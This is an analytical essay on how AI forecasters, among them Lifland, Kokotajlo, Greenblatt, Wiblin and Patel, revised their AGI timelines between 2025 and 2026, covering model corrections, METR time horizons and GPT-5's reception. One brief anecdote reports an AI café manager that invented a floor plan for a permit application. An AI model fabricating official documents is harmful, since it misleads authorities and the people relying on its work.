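The AI Futures Project record doesn't show how much of Lifland's two-year revision in July came from corrections to the model and how much from "downlift". The May corrections could account for most of it, since they had moved the two methods' forecasts by 18 and 15 months. But in April Lifland had set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes of this kind, so he had less reason to move it as far. The effect of titotal's critique is harder to estimate, because the May changes came before it and nobody published how much the points Lifland conceded in June changed the dates. His reply originally said the critique would not move his median significantly, but he later edited it to say that it plausibly would. The bug may have been the reason. He was posting versions of the model with the bug fixed by August, but it isn't clear whether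 he had found it by July.

In the METR trial that probably lay behind the "downlift", developers worked more slowly with AI tools and overestimated how much the tools helped. This casts doubt on AI researchers' claims that AI is already speeding up their work. The April model calculated later speed-ups from the present one. If AI makes research only 1.02 times as fast today, rather than 1.1, the corrected formula gives 1.39 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. If AI makes researchers slower, the formula doesn't work, because there is no gain to multiply. However, the trial involved people working on their own open-source projects, whereas the model concerned AI company staff. The trial was a good reason to lower the starting value, but weak evidence about how useful AI would be several years later.

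### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, scaled up to reflect software improvements that get more out of the same hardware. The model still uses METR's trend, but only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It then calculates when a leading company will have that much, given forecasts of the company's computing power and research staff.

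The model represents AI's help with research as a feedback loop. Human programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments together. The model calculates total research effort from their coding, the computing power available to run the experiments, and the research taste of whoever chooses them. More effort speeds up software improvement, and so the growth of effective compute. The resulting AI can do more of the coding and eventually has better research taste, which increases the effort again.

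The loop is held back because each software improvement takes more effort than the last, and because even a company with unlimited programmers would have to wait for computing power to run its experiments. Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding therefore matter less, and the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste. At Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations, and computing power also grows in the full model.

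The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the original April version, using Lifland's median inputs and the faster time-horizon curve. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference approximately as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years |
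| Slower forecast growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Limited computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Only the first row is clearly new evidence about AI progress, and it accounts for about seven months out of five years. Even that may be too much, because the estimate uses only 80% horizons and leaves out the good 50% result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last two rows, which account for three years, are modeling changes, including the allowance for diminishing returns and the fix for the speed-up bug. The forecast for computing power and staff is harder to classify because it is a judgment about the AI industry that new information could have influenced.

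The delay was three and a quarter years compared with the constant curve, which had given September 2028. The project's "3-5 years" comes from this comparison. Both figures overstate what Lifland learned in the autumn, because they are measured from the April version and the May update had already included an allowance for diminishing returns.

The shape of the curve was still disputed after the new model came out. Its authors still preferred to assume that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last, because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. When Kokotajlo switched his version to constant doubling times, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon was doubling every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date became 2030. He wasn't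 sure the recent pace would last, because AI companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they couldn't keep expanding it as fast once it took up most of their training budget.

### New inputs in 2026

By April 2026, in an update with colleagues, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, based on new measurements. He had also lowered his horizon requirement from three working years to one, a change based on judgment. A simple calculation suggests the shorter doubling time mattered more. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, so reaching three working years takes 13.8 doublings, or 76 months at the old rate. Cutting the doubling time to four months saves 21 months, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another six. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year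 and a half in total, probably because the doublings in his full model get shorter anyway, which makes both inputs less important.

These revisions changed the inputs, but in August the authors also changed the method. Lifland and colleagues admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had wondered in December whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling.

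Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If u₀ is today's uplift and D is the time in which the gain above 1 doubles, the uplift after t months is

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own improvement, gave a date near the end of 2027.

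The main advantage of this method is that its forecast depends much less on the uplift chosen to define an Automated Coder. Using the full model's figure of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift is a bigger problem. A newer METR study, which Lifland and colleagues cite, found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 1.2 today gives a forecast of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

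The growth rate also relied on Anthropic's surveys, in which the uplift staff reported had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors suspected that staff exaggerated, as METR's 2025 trial would suggest, but argued that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was getting worse. After adjusting for an unusually strong model, they estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months from the surveys. Kokotajlo used five months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

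The third method used revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The authors gave the most weight to uplift.

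Their dates moved only slightly in August, and some of the changes to the model pushed them later. The model now included the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. They also corrected an approximation that had made the dates too early by ignoring AI's existing contribution to research.

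The November evidence concerned AI's contribution to the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues used this to derive their figure of 1.7 times for AI alone. That figure put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although progress on most other measures had been behind it. Speeding up progress 1.7 times is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power.

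The authors reused the August model, which simulates many futures with different inputs, but kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of the futures in Kokotajlo's version had reached that level. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The authors compared this result with several simpler extrapolations.

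| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| AI's effect on research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

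The filtered date is the earliest partly because most of the futures that passed the filter start from an extreme position. In the median one, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required AI's contribution in May to be only 1.2 times, the dates moved later. The simpler methods are less independent than they look, since they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself.

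Filtering doesn't fix whatever made the model give such a low probability to METR's finding. Lifland and colleagues considered wrong inputs and missing mechanisms as possible causes, but called their analysis highly preliminary. The finding concerns AI's early help with research, which they had estimated to be lower in December, adding two years to the forecast. If METR is right, they may have lowered that estimate too far. The April 2025 model had assumed much more early help, but partly because of a bug and a failure to allow for diminishing returns, so a high reading in 2026 doesn't show that the model reached its dates in a sound way.

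## What other safety researchers and commentators wrote when they revised

Lifland moved his dates in 2025 mainly because his model had faults, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, moved his because AI had progressed more slowly than he had thought it might. Greenblatt published his update on Redwood Research's blog on 20 August, thirteen days after GPT-5 came out. Since the start of 2025, he had lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability that it would do so by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

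### From 25 minutes to a month

At the start of the year, Greenblatt took seriously some arguments that progress would be very fast because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. If those arguments had been right, the best models might have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short, or about ten months behind at the pace he now expected.

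In a short social media post, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had lengthened his timeline because GPT-5 was "slightly below trend" and progress that year had not been fast. He was saying only that an unusually fast scenario had not happened, which is a much weaker claim than that AI had stalled. AI had still improved somewhat faster in 2025 than its historical average.

He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. He cared more about when AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, because he thought AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. A working month is 400 times as long as GPT-5's 80% horizon, which METR put at about 25 minutes, so the horizon has to double 8.6 times. The table shows when that would happen, counting from GPT-5's release.

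| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average | July 2030 |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation | August 2029 |
| 135 days | Pace of 2025 | October 2028 |
| 96 days | Greenblatt's figure for reaching it by the start of 2028 | November 2027 |

His own result was that month-long tasks were four years away. He gave only about a 25% chance that AI would manage them by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double more than twice as fast as its long-run average. Even the pace of 2025 would miss that deadline by nine months. (Starting from 25 minutes, the pace required is about 101 days, so he may have used a slightly lower horizon.)

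An AI that can do month-long benchmark tasks may still be far from replacing research engineers. Greenblatt's median estimate for that gap was around two years, and he thought going from automated engineering to fully automated AI research might take another 3 to 18 months. Adding both to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his 45% chance by the start of 2033.

These gaps also explain why he gave full automation by 2029 only a 15% chance. If AI has a 25% chance of mastering month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and then a less than even chance of automating the rest within a year, that route contributes at most 12 or 13 percentage points. The remainder must come from other routes. He wrote that most futures with full automation before 2028 now seemed to need a fairly large breakthrough.

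The later date moved much less because the evidence partly cancelled out. METR's trend had continued for another year, which made it more reasonable to extrapolate a fairly fast doubling time into the 2030s. Greenblatt thought this could justify raising his 50%, but he gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress. A reader asked whether he was updating too much on one model's release, but his argument also relied on the whole year's trend.

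Kokotajlo still expected AGI sooner than Greenblatt did, and Greenblatt gave two reasons for this in a footnote. First, Kokotajlo thought there was about a 35% chance that the horizon would double twice as fast as the 170-day trend on the way to month-long tasks, because each doubling would be easier than the last. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. Doubling every 85 days would bring month-long tasks in August 2027, two years earlier than in Greenblatt's main calculation. Second, Greenblatt expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did between month-long tasks and automated engineering.

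They first disagreed over the faster curve that titotal had criticized in June. Greenblatt accepted that doublings would eventually get easier, but thought this would matter little before tasks reached a month in length. A constant doubling time still fitted the data well. He also argued that someone who can handle a project of several months has most of the skills needed for one lasting years, while someone who can handle a week's work may not be able to handle a project of several months. If so, doublings start to get easier for people at around a few months, and he expected this to happen at longer tasks for AI.

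Greenblatt later complained that some people thought his timelines had shifted a lot when they had changed only moderately. He said his median had moved about two years, from January 2032 to January 2034, and admitted that he had partly reconstructed the first date. The August post implied that his median at the start of the year was January 2033, so his two accounts of that median differ by a year.

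### Greenblatt's return to earlier dates

Greenblatt made his next large update in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to perhaps 26%, almost exactly what it had been in January 2025.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations. Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again, which made the earlier results harder to dismiss as ordinary variation. He had also seen AI make progress on software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results could be checked easily and with few resources. On such projects, AI can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them, so a bad decision along the way does little lasting damage.

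Greenblatt tried using AI on two projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. He had previously expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100.

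Greenblatt had less success with a hard AI research task, where the AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Most AI research also involves expensive experiments, so an AI can't keep trying things until something works. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. The evidence that impressed him therefore came mostly from a kind of work that makes up only a small part of AI research, and he expected an AI that excelled only at that work to speed up research only moderately.

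A reader of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues questioned whether the new time horizon data could justify such a large revision. Using a doubling time of 125 days, the reader calculated that AI would manage month-long tasks in February 2029. That was only about six months earlier than in Greenblatt's August post, but Greenblatt's median had moved by two years. Greenblatt evidently replied that he now also expected more help from AI and expected the easier doublings to start earlier. He had moved towards Kokotajlo's position on when those doublings would start, which they had disagreed about in August.

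As of April 2026, Greenblatt's median for AI R&D parity was early 2031. Parity is the point at which a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020, and it is slightly easier to reach than full automation. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the idea of parity, had a median of early 2030 for a comparable milestone. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after his median for parity. He warned that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved them noticeably in the previous week.

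He remained sceptical of the earliest dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. The April numbers are consistent with this, because a 26% chance by the end of 2028 leaves only a small chance for early 2027.

### Why Wiblin thought opinion had changed twice

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why timelines had lengthened in an episode recorded on 29 January 2026. A senior employee at an AI company had told Wiblin that his own timeline lengthened when reasoning models' gains in mathematics and code failed to carry over to messier work. The employee had thought such a carry-over might produce surprisingly rapid progress, but had now more or less ruled that out.

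The cost of thinking time was another reason. Wiblin said more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was affordable, but the world didn't have enough chips to spend ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. Some agents doing METR's longer tasks might already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer. If companies couldn't repeat the increase in thinking time, progress in 2026 and 2027 might be slower than in 2025.

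Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, which they pay for once per model rather than once per question. However, the researcher Toby Ord estimated that this training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Wiblin thought the available chips could not support another thousandfold expansion of this training.

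Several older doubts also got more attention in late 2025. AI did better in demonstrations than in most workplaces, and it didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. AI companies do a lot besides software engineering, so free and instant code might speed up their research only modestly. With diminishing returns to research, a company might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress.

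At that point Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, given some surprising breakthroughs, and found it plausible in 2029 or 2030.

By July he was calling the January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dated the change in mood to December 2025, when programmers using Opus 4.5 found they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on learning on the job or the other supposed obstacles. More computing power and reinforcement learning had simply made the models less likely to go wrong at each step.

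He also withdrew much of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research had analyzed METR's tasks and found that AI's costs stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, but mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a human did them. He cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but it still weakened one of the better technical arguments for expecting a slowdown.

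Wiblin shortened his timeline for five reasons. Useful agents had come about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and AI company revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic was reporting that AI had sped up its research, and its large new model, Mythos, had arrived about three months ahead of the previous trend. Thinking time was also cheaper than he had believed. METR's time horizons didn't change his mind, since they had grown about as fast as he expected.

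He was cautious about some of this evidence too. Anthropic found that Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time in cases where the company's researchers believed they had taken a wrong one. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. Other AI systems judged the suggestions. Mythos's jump also looked more like a result of its size than the start of faster progress, because its successor two months later was back on the old trend.

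The only development that made his timeline longer was AI's poor performance on messy real-world work. One example was a Stockholm café that the company Andon Labs had put under an AI manager. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. Within two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so this is weak evidence of how AI compares with people, but it does show how different running a café is from a coding benchmark.

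Overall, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year. He could now imagine fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knew whether training on checkable problems would eventually make AI good at running a business or a research programme. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who had written that March, in a personal capacity, that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

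### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Wiblin's point about new employees came largely from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel had lengthened his timeline before GPT-5 came out. In June 2025, he described spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He rated the models about five out of ten at these tasks and found that they didn't get better with practice.

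Patel thought that without continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, AI would automate many tasks but few whole jobs. A human editor improves by noticing small errors and gradually learning what an employer wants, while a model loses most of what it has picked up when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, a method by which nobody would learn to play, however good the notes.

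He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Someone who appears to be Kokotajlo replied, roughly agreeing with the first date but putting the second at the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could do the coding, research would speed up so much that ideas that had seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within the year.

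Greenblatt replied that people may learn on the job roughly as reinforcement learning does, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He said AI was worse at judging its own work and needed far more examples, but was improving at both. He expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could learn from as few examples as the best humans. If he is right, continual learning is not an obstacle to automating AI research, the milestone most safety researchers were forecasting, even if it is essential for most other jobs.

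In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for huge numbers of practice exercises in which models learned to use web browsers or spreadsheets. He argued that the exercises were pointless if models would soon learn such things for themselves, and that AGI wasn't close if they wouldn't. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI.

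The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A firm that expects to automate research in three years still needs customers in the meantime, and customers will pay for a model that can use a spreadsheet. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools but argued that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, and often to one day's work.

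Patel expected AGI within "the next decade or two", meaning AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The second range runs from late 2030 to late 2035 and includes his June date of 2032, so it gives no clear sign that he revised his view after GPT-5. He also expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without reaching AGI. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. This suggests that Patel underestimated how much AI could earn without continual learning, but it doesn't contradict his view that revenue can grow enormously before AI can do whole jobs.

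### Karpathy's decade

On 17 October 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast released an interview with the programmer and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy under the title "AGI is still a decade away". According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy based the estimate on 15 years of experience with predictions and on what felt right to him. Zvi thought a decade sounded like a very long time to get agents to work, and still slow, though less strange, for full AGI. He suspected Karpathy's standard for agents was so high that meeting it would require AGI.

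Two months later, Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and their effect on his profession to an earthquake. Wiblin called this a complete reversal, which was true for coding agents, since Karpathy had dismissed agents as "slop" in October.

However, the remarks Wiblin quotes don't include a new date for AGI, so they don't show that Karpathy had abandoned his ten-year estimate. Someone can be astonished by a coding tool and still think AI is ten years from doing everything else. The October interview isn't evidence that he lengthened his timeline either, unless he had earlier expected AGI sooner. People cited him as part of the move away from short timelines mainly because he gave the ten-year estimate that autumn.

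### People who did not lengthen

Some safety figures kept warning of very short timelines throughout 2025. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), an Atlantic article published the month GPT-5 came out, quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the magazine that "something we could lose control over" was two years away. Both men clearly hadn't joined those who lengthened their timelines. But neither statement is a median forecast of AGI, and Soares gave no date, so it is impossible to say exactly how much either man had revised.

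A commenter on Lifland's January 2026 post on his and Kokotajlo's forecasts wrote that their own median for AGI had stayed around 2032 or 2033, perhaps moving a year earlier. The evidence from 2025 had changed which routes to AGI seemed likely more than it had changed the date. AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad made some routes to AGI in 2026 or 2027 more plausible, while its uneven abilities elsewhere made other early routes less plausible. Signs that companies might earn enough to build much larger data centres raised the commenter's probability of AGI in the early 2030s.

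This commenter had the same year's evidence as Greenblatt, including the reasoning models' uneven progress, but revised in the opposite direction, if at all. One reason is that the commenter's forecast relied more on how much computing power the industry could build over a decade. Growing revenue affects that amount, but one year of slightly disappointing models hardly does.

Among other forum commenters, one who had expected AGI between 2024 and 2027 dropped the years that had passed and still expected it before 2028. Another, who had put only about 10% on AGI by the end of 2027, said their timeline hadn't notably changed. A third, replying to Greenblatt's note about his revised median, had moved from similar dates to 2027 or 2028 because staff at OpenAI and xAI sounded confident about further reinforcement learning. That update depends heavily on trusting people who have reasons to sound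 confident, but it shortened a timeline when most published revisions were lengthening them.

Some researchers inside AI companies were another exception. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that these researchers had not retracted their early dates and were repeating them more firmly, both in public and in private. Their update gives no names or numbers, and they noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

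### How common the lengthening was

The best evidence that many people in AI safety lengthened their timelines comes from a journalist's interviews for MIT Technology Review in late 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* covers these interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had "lengthened slightly" over the previous year. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time."

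These researchers and commentators generally regarded the disappointment over GPT-5 as a distraction, so their slightly longer timelines don't mean they thought progress had stalled. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it was more important how much timelines had shrunk since ChatGPT. People who once expected AGI to be many decades away now mostly expected it to be between a few years and 20 years away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for worrying had never depended on AGI being imminent.

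In the article on Kokotajlo's revision that the Irish Examiner ran in January, Malcolm Murray said "a lot of other people" had been pushing their timelines out over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Murray specialises in AI risk management and helped write the International AI Safety Report, so he would have heard such conversations, and the 20 interviews support his claim that timelines were getting longer. But he named nobody and gave no numbers, so we can't tell from his remark how many people had changed their timelines or by how much.

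One reason Murray gave was that people were starting to appreciate the enormous inertia that would delay "complete societal change". This is a good reason to expect AI to transform the economy later, but it would not necessarily delay the first system capable of automating AI research. Some of the people Murray had in mind may have changed their expectations about society without changing their AGI dates.

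People are also more likely to write about their timelines after changing them, which skews the sample of published views. Suppose that 100 researchers follow AI closely, and 20 move their dates later, 10 move them earlier and 70 don't change them. If half of those who changed their dates write a post, but only one in ten of the rest do, there will be 10 posts reporting longer timelines, 5 reporting shorter ones and 7 reporting no change. Almost half of the posts then report longer timelines, although only a fifth of the researchers lengthened theirs. These numbers are invented, but several of the unchanged forecasts described above are on record only because someone asked or because the forecaster commented on someone else's revision.

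Journalists also select which views to report. Murray's remark appeared in a story about a forecaster who had moved later, and MIT Technology Review ran its interviews in a package about correcting hype. The interviewer asked 20 people, including some who might never have written about their timelines, so the interviews are better evidence than a collection of blog posts. But he chose prominent people in AI safety, who don't represent AI researchers in general.

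The people who revised had also been reading and talking to each other. Kokotajlo announced his August revision the day after talking with Greenblatt. Wiblin drew on Greenblatt, Patel and the AI Futures Project in his January explanation, and both he and Patel relied on Ord's estimate of how inefficient reinforcement learning was. Several of them pushed their timelines later within the same few months partly in response to the same few arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

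## Whether one model launch should change a long-range forecast

In the weeks after GPT-5 came out, several writers argued that the launch should hardly change anyone's AGI timeline. OpenAI had built the model to be cheap and fast for a mass audience, earlier models had already delivered much of the improvement since GPT-4, and GPT-5 was about as capable as past trends predicted. If so, people's disappointment with it was weak evidence about when AGI would arrive. These claims are fairly sound. But they don't show that forecasters should have ignored 2025, because some forecasters had thought that year might bring a leap.

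### A cheap model for a mass audience

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had mainly pushed for "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability". In remarks that Zvi quoted in *GPT-5*, he also said OpenAI could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated in *GPT-5* that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. He thought these users gained more from speed and ease of use than they would have from extra intelligence.

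Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a leap because each new numbered GPT model before it had brought one. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as their predecessors, and that GPT-5 had not. The AI newsletter Transformer relied on this point in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch. Its author had first called GPT-5 "surprisingly incremental", then decided that this impression was too hasty a basis for any conclusion about AI progress.

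GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that new reasoning techniques let a company cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $2 million on the new training and $20 million on pretraining matched what had previously taken $200 million of pretraining. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

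Epoch was less sure that running costs explained the choice, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small, cheap one. Whatever the reason, GPT-5 was not a test of what a hundredfold larger model could do, so it couldn't show that scaling had failed.

The launch couldn't show that scaling still worked, either. Greenblatt took OpenAI's decision not to use a much better pretrained model as some evidence that the company expected little from more pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning. Wildeford was unsure whether OpenAI had decided against using GPT-4.5 as a base for speed or because it didn't help. Epoch thought the preference for reinforcement learning was temporary, because companies could keep expanding it at that pace for only about another year before they needed larger training runs again.

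People's first impressions of GPT-5 were an even poorer guide to its abilities. The system that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model broke at launch, OpenAI withdrew older models that users liked, and many of the complaints were about personality. None of these problems would delay AGI. Zvi also argued that critics were often judging the fast version, which was meant for ordinary users, rather than the slower versions that showed what OpenAI could do.

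### A leap spread over many releases

GPT-5 also looked less impressive because people compared it with very recent models. It scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest of any model at the time, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists two models at 147 that had come out in June and July, one of them from OpenAI. Anyone who had kept up with new releases saw an improvement of three points.

When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, most people compared it with much older technology. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* made this its main complaint about the press coverage. New Scientist had reported that, on many benchmarks, the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were smaller than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It cited MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain,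 because only 14 points remained. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real coding problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

METR's time horizon is the better comparison because it has no such ceiling, and it grew slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated that the 50% horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first increase took 34 months, a doubling every 6.6 months, and the second took 29 months, a doubling every 6.2 months. Obsolete, using slightly different figures, conceded that the smaller second increase suggested a relative slowdown, but that increase also took five months less.

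Epoch's other comparisons deserve less weight because Epoch deliberately chose benchmarks that each earlier model had struggled with, which makes any later model look good.

The name GPT-5 was probably the main reason progress seemed to have stalled. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given that name to o1, its first reasoning model, and a commenter whom Zvi quoted would have given it to o3. Either choice would have let the public see a leap months earlier, though AI capabilities would have developed the same way. Nathan Lambert made a related point in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, writing that progress had felt slower for a while because companies released models so often that each step was small.

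### Which trend GPT-5 was on

Wildeford's forecasting model had predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that AI was progressing exactly as fast as he had thought and left his median for AGI at 2033.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". She was probably comparing it with the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes, which would have grown to about 1 hour 28 minutes by August 2025 at that pace, and GPT-5 easily beat this. GPT-5 did less well against the faster pace of 2024 and 2025.

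It was also fairly easy for GPT-5 to be on trend, because the top of Wildeford's interval is about three times the bottom. That gap is 1.65 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the seven-month rate. METR's own range for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours. A forecaster can't tell from a single launch whether AI is a few months ahead of schedule or behind. This supports the advice not to change forecasts much because of GPT-5, but it also means that Wildeford went too far in writing that GPT-5 had "confirmed all the pre-existing trends".

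### What the missing leap ruled out

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people concluded that reasoning models might improve extremely fast during 2025. Wildeford wrote that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been a major leap. It wasn't, and he counted this strongly against the idea, though he didn't change his median.

These two positions are compatible. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster considers three possible futures, each with one date for AGI, and then sees a launch that is right on trend.

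| Future | AGI arrives | Probability before | Chance of an on-trend launch | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 2028 | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Steady progress | 2031 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| A long stall | 2046 | 25% | 30% | 15% |

The median forecast for AGI is 2031 both before and after the launch, but the chance of AGI by 2028 has fallen by ten percentage points. Very late dates have also become less likely. So a forecaster can keep the same median and still have good reason to worry less about the next three years.

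A reader told Wildeford that an on-trend result should reduce the uncertainty around the average arrival date without changing the average, which would move the median slightly later. In the table, the median stays the same and the average moves about a year earlier, because the launch made a long stall less likely. The reader's rule works only if the evidence leaves the average unchanged.

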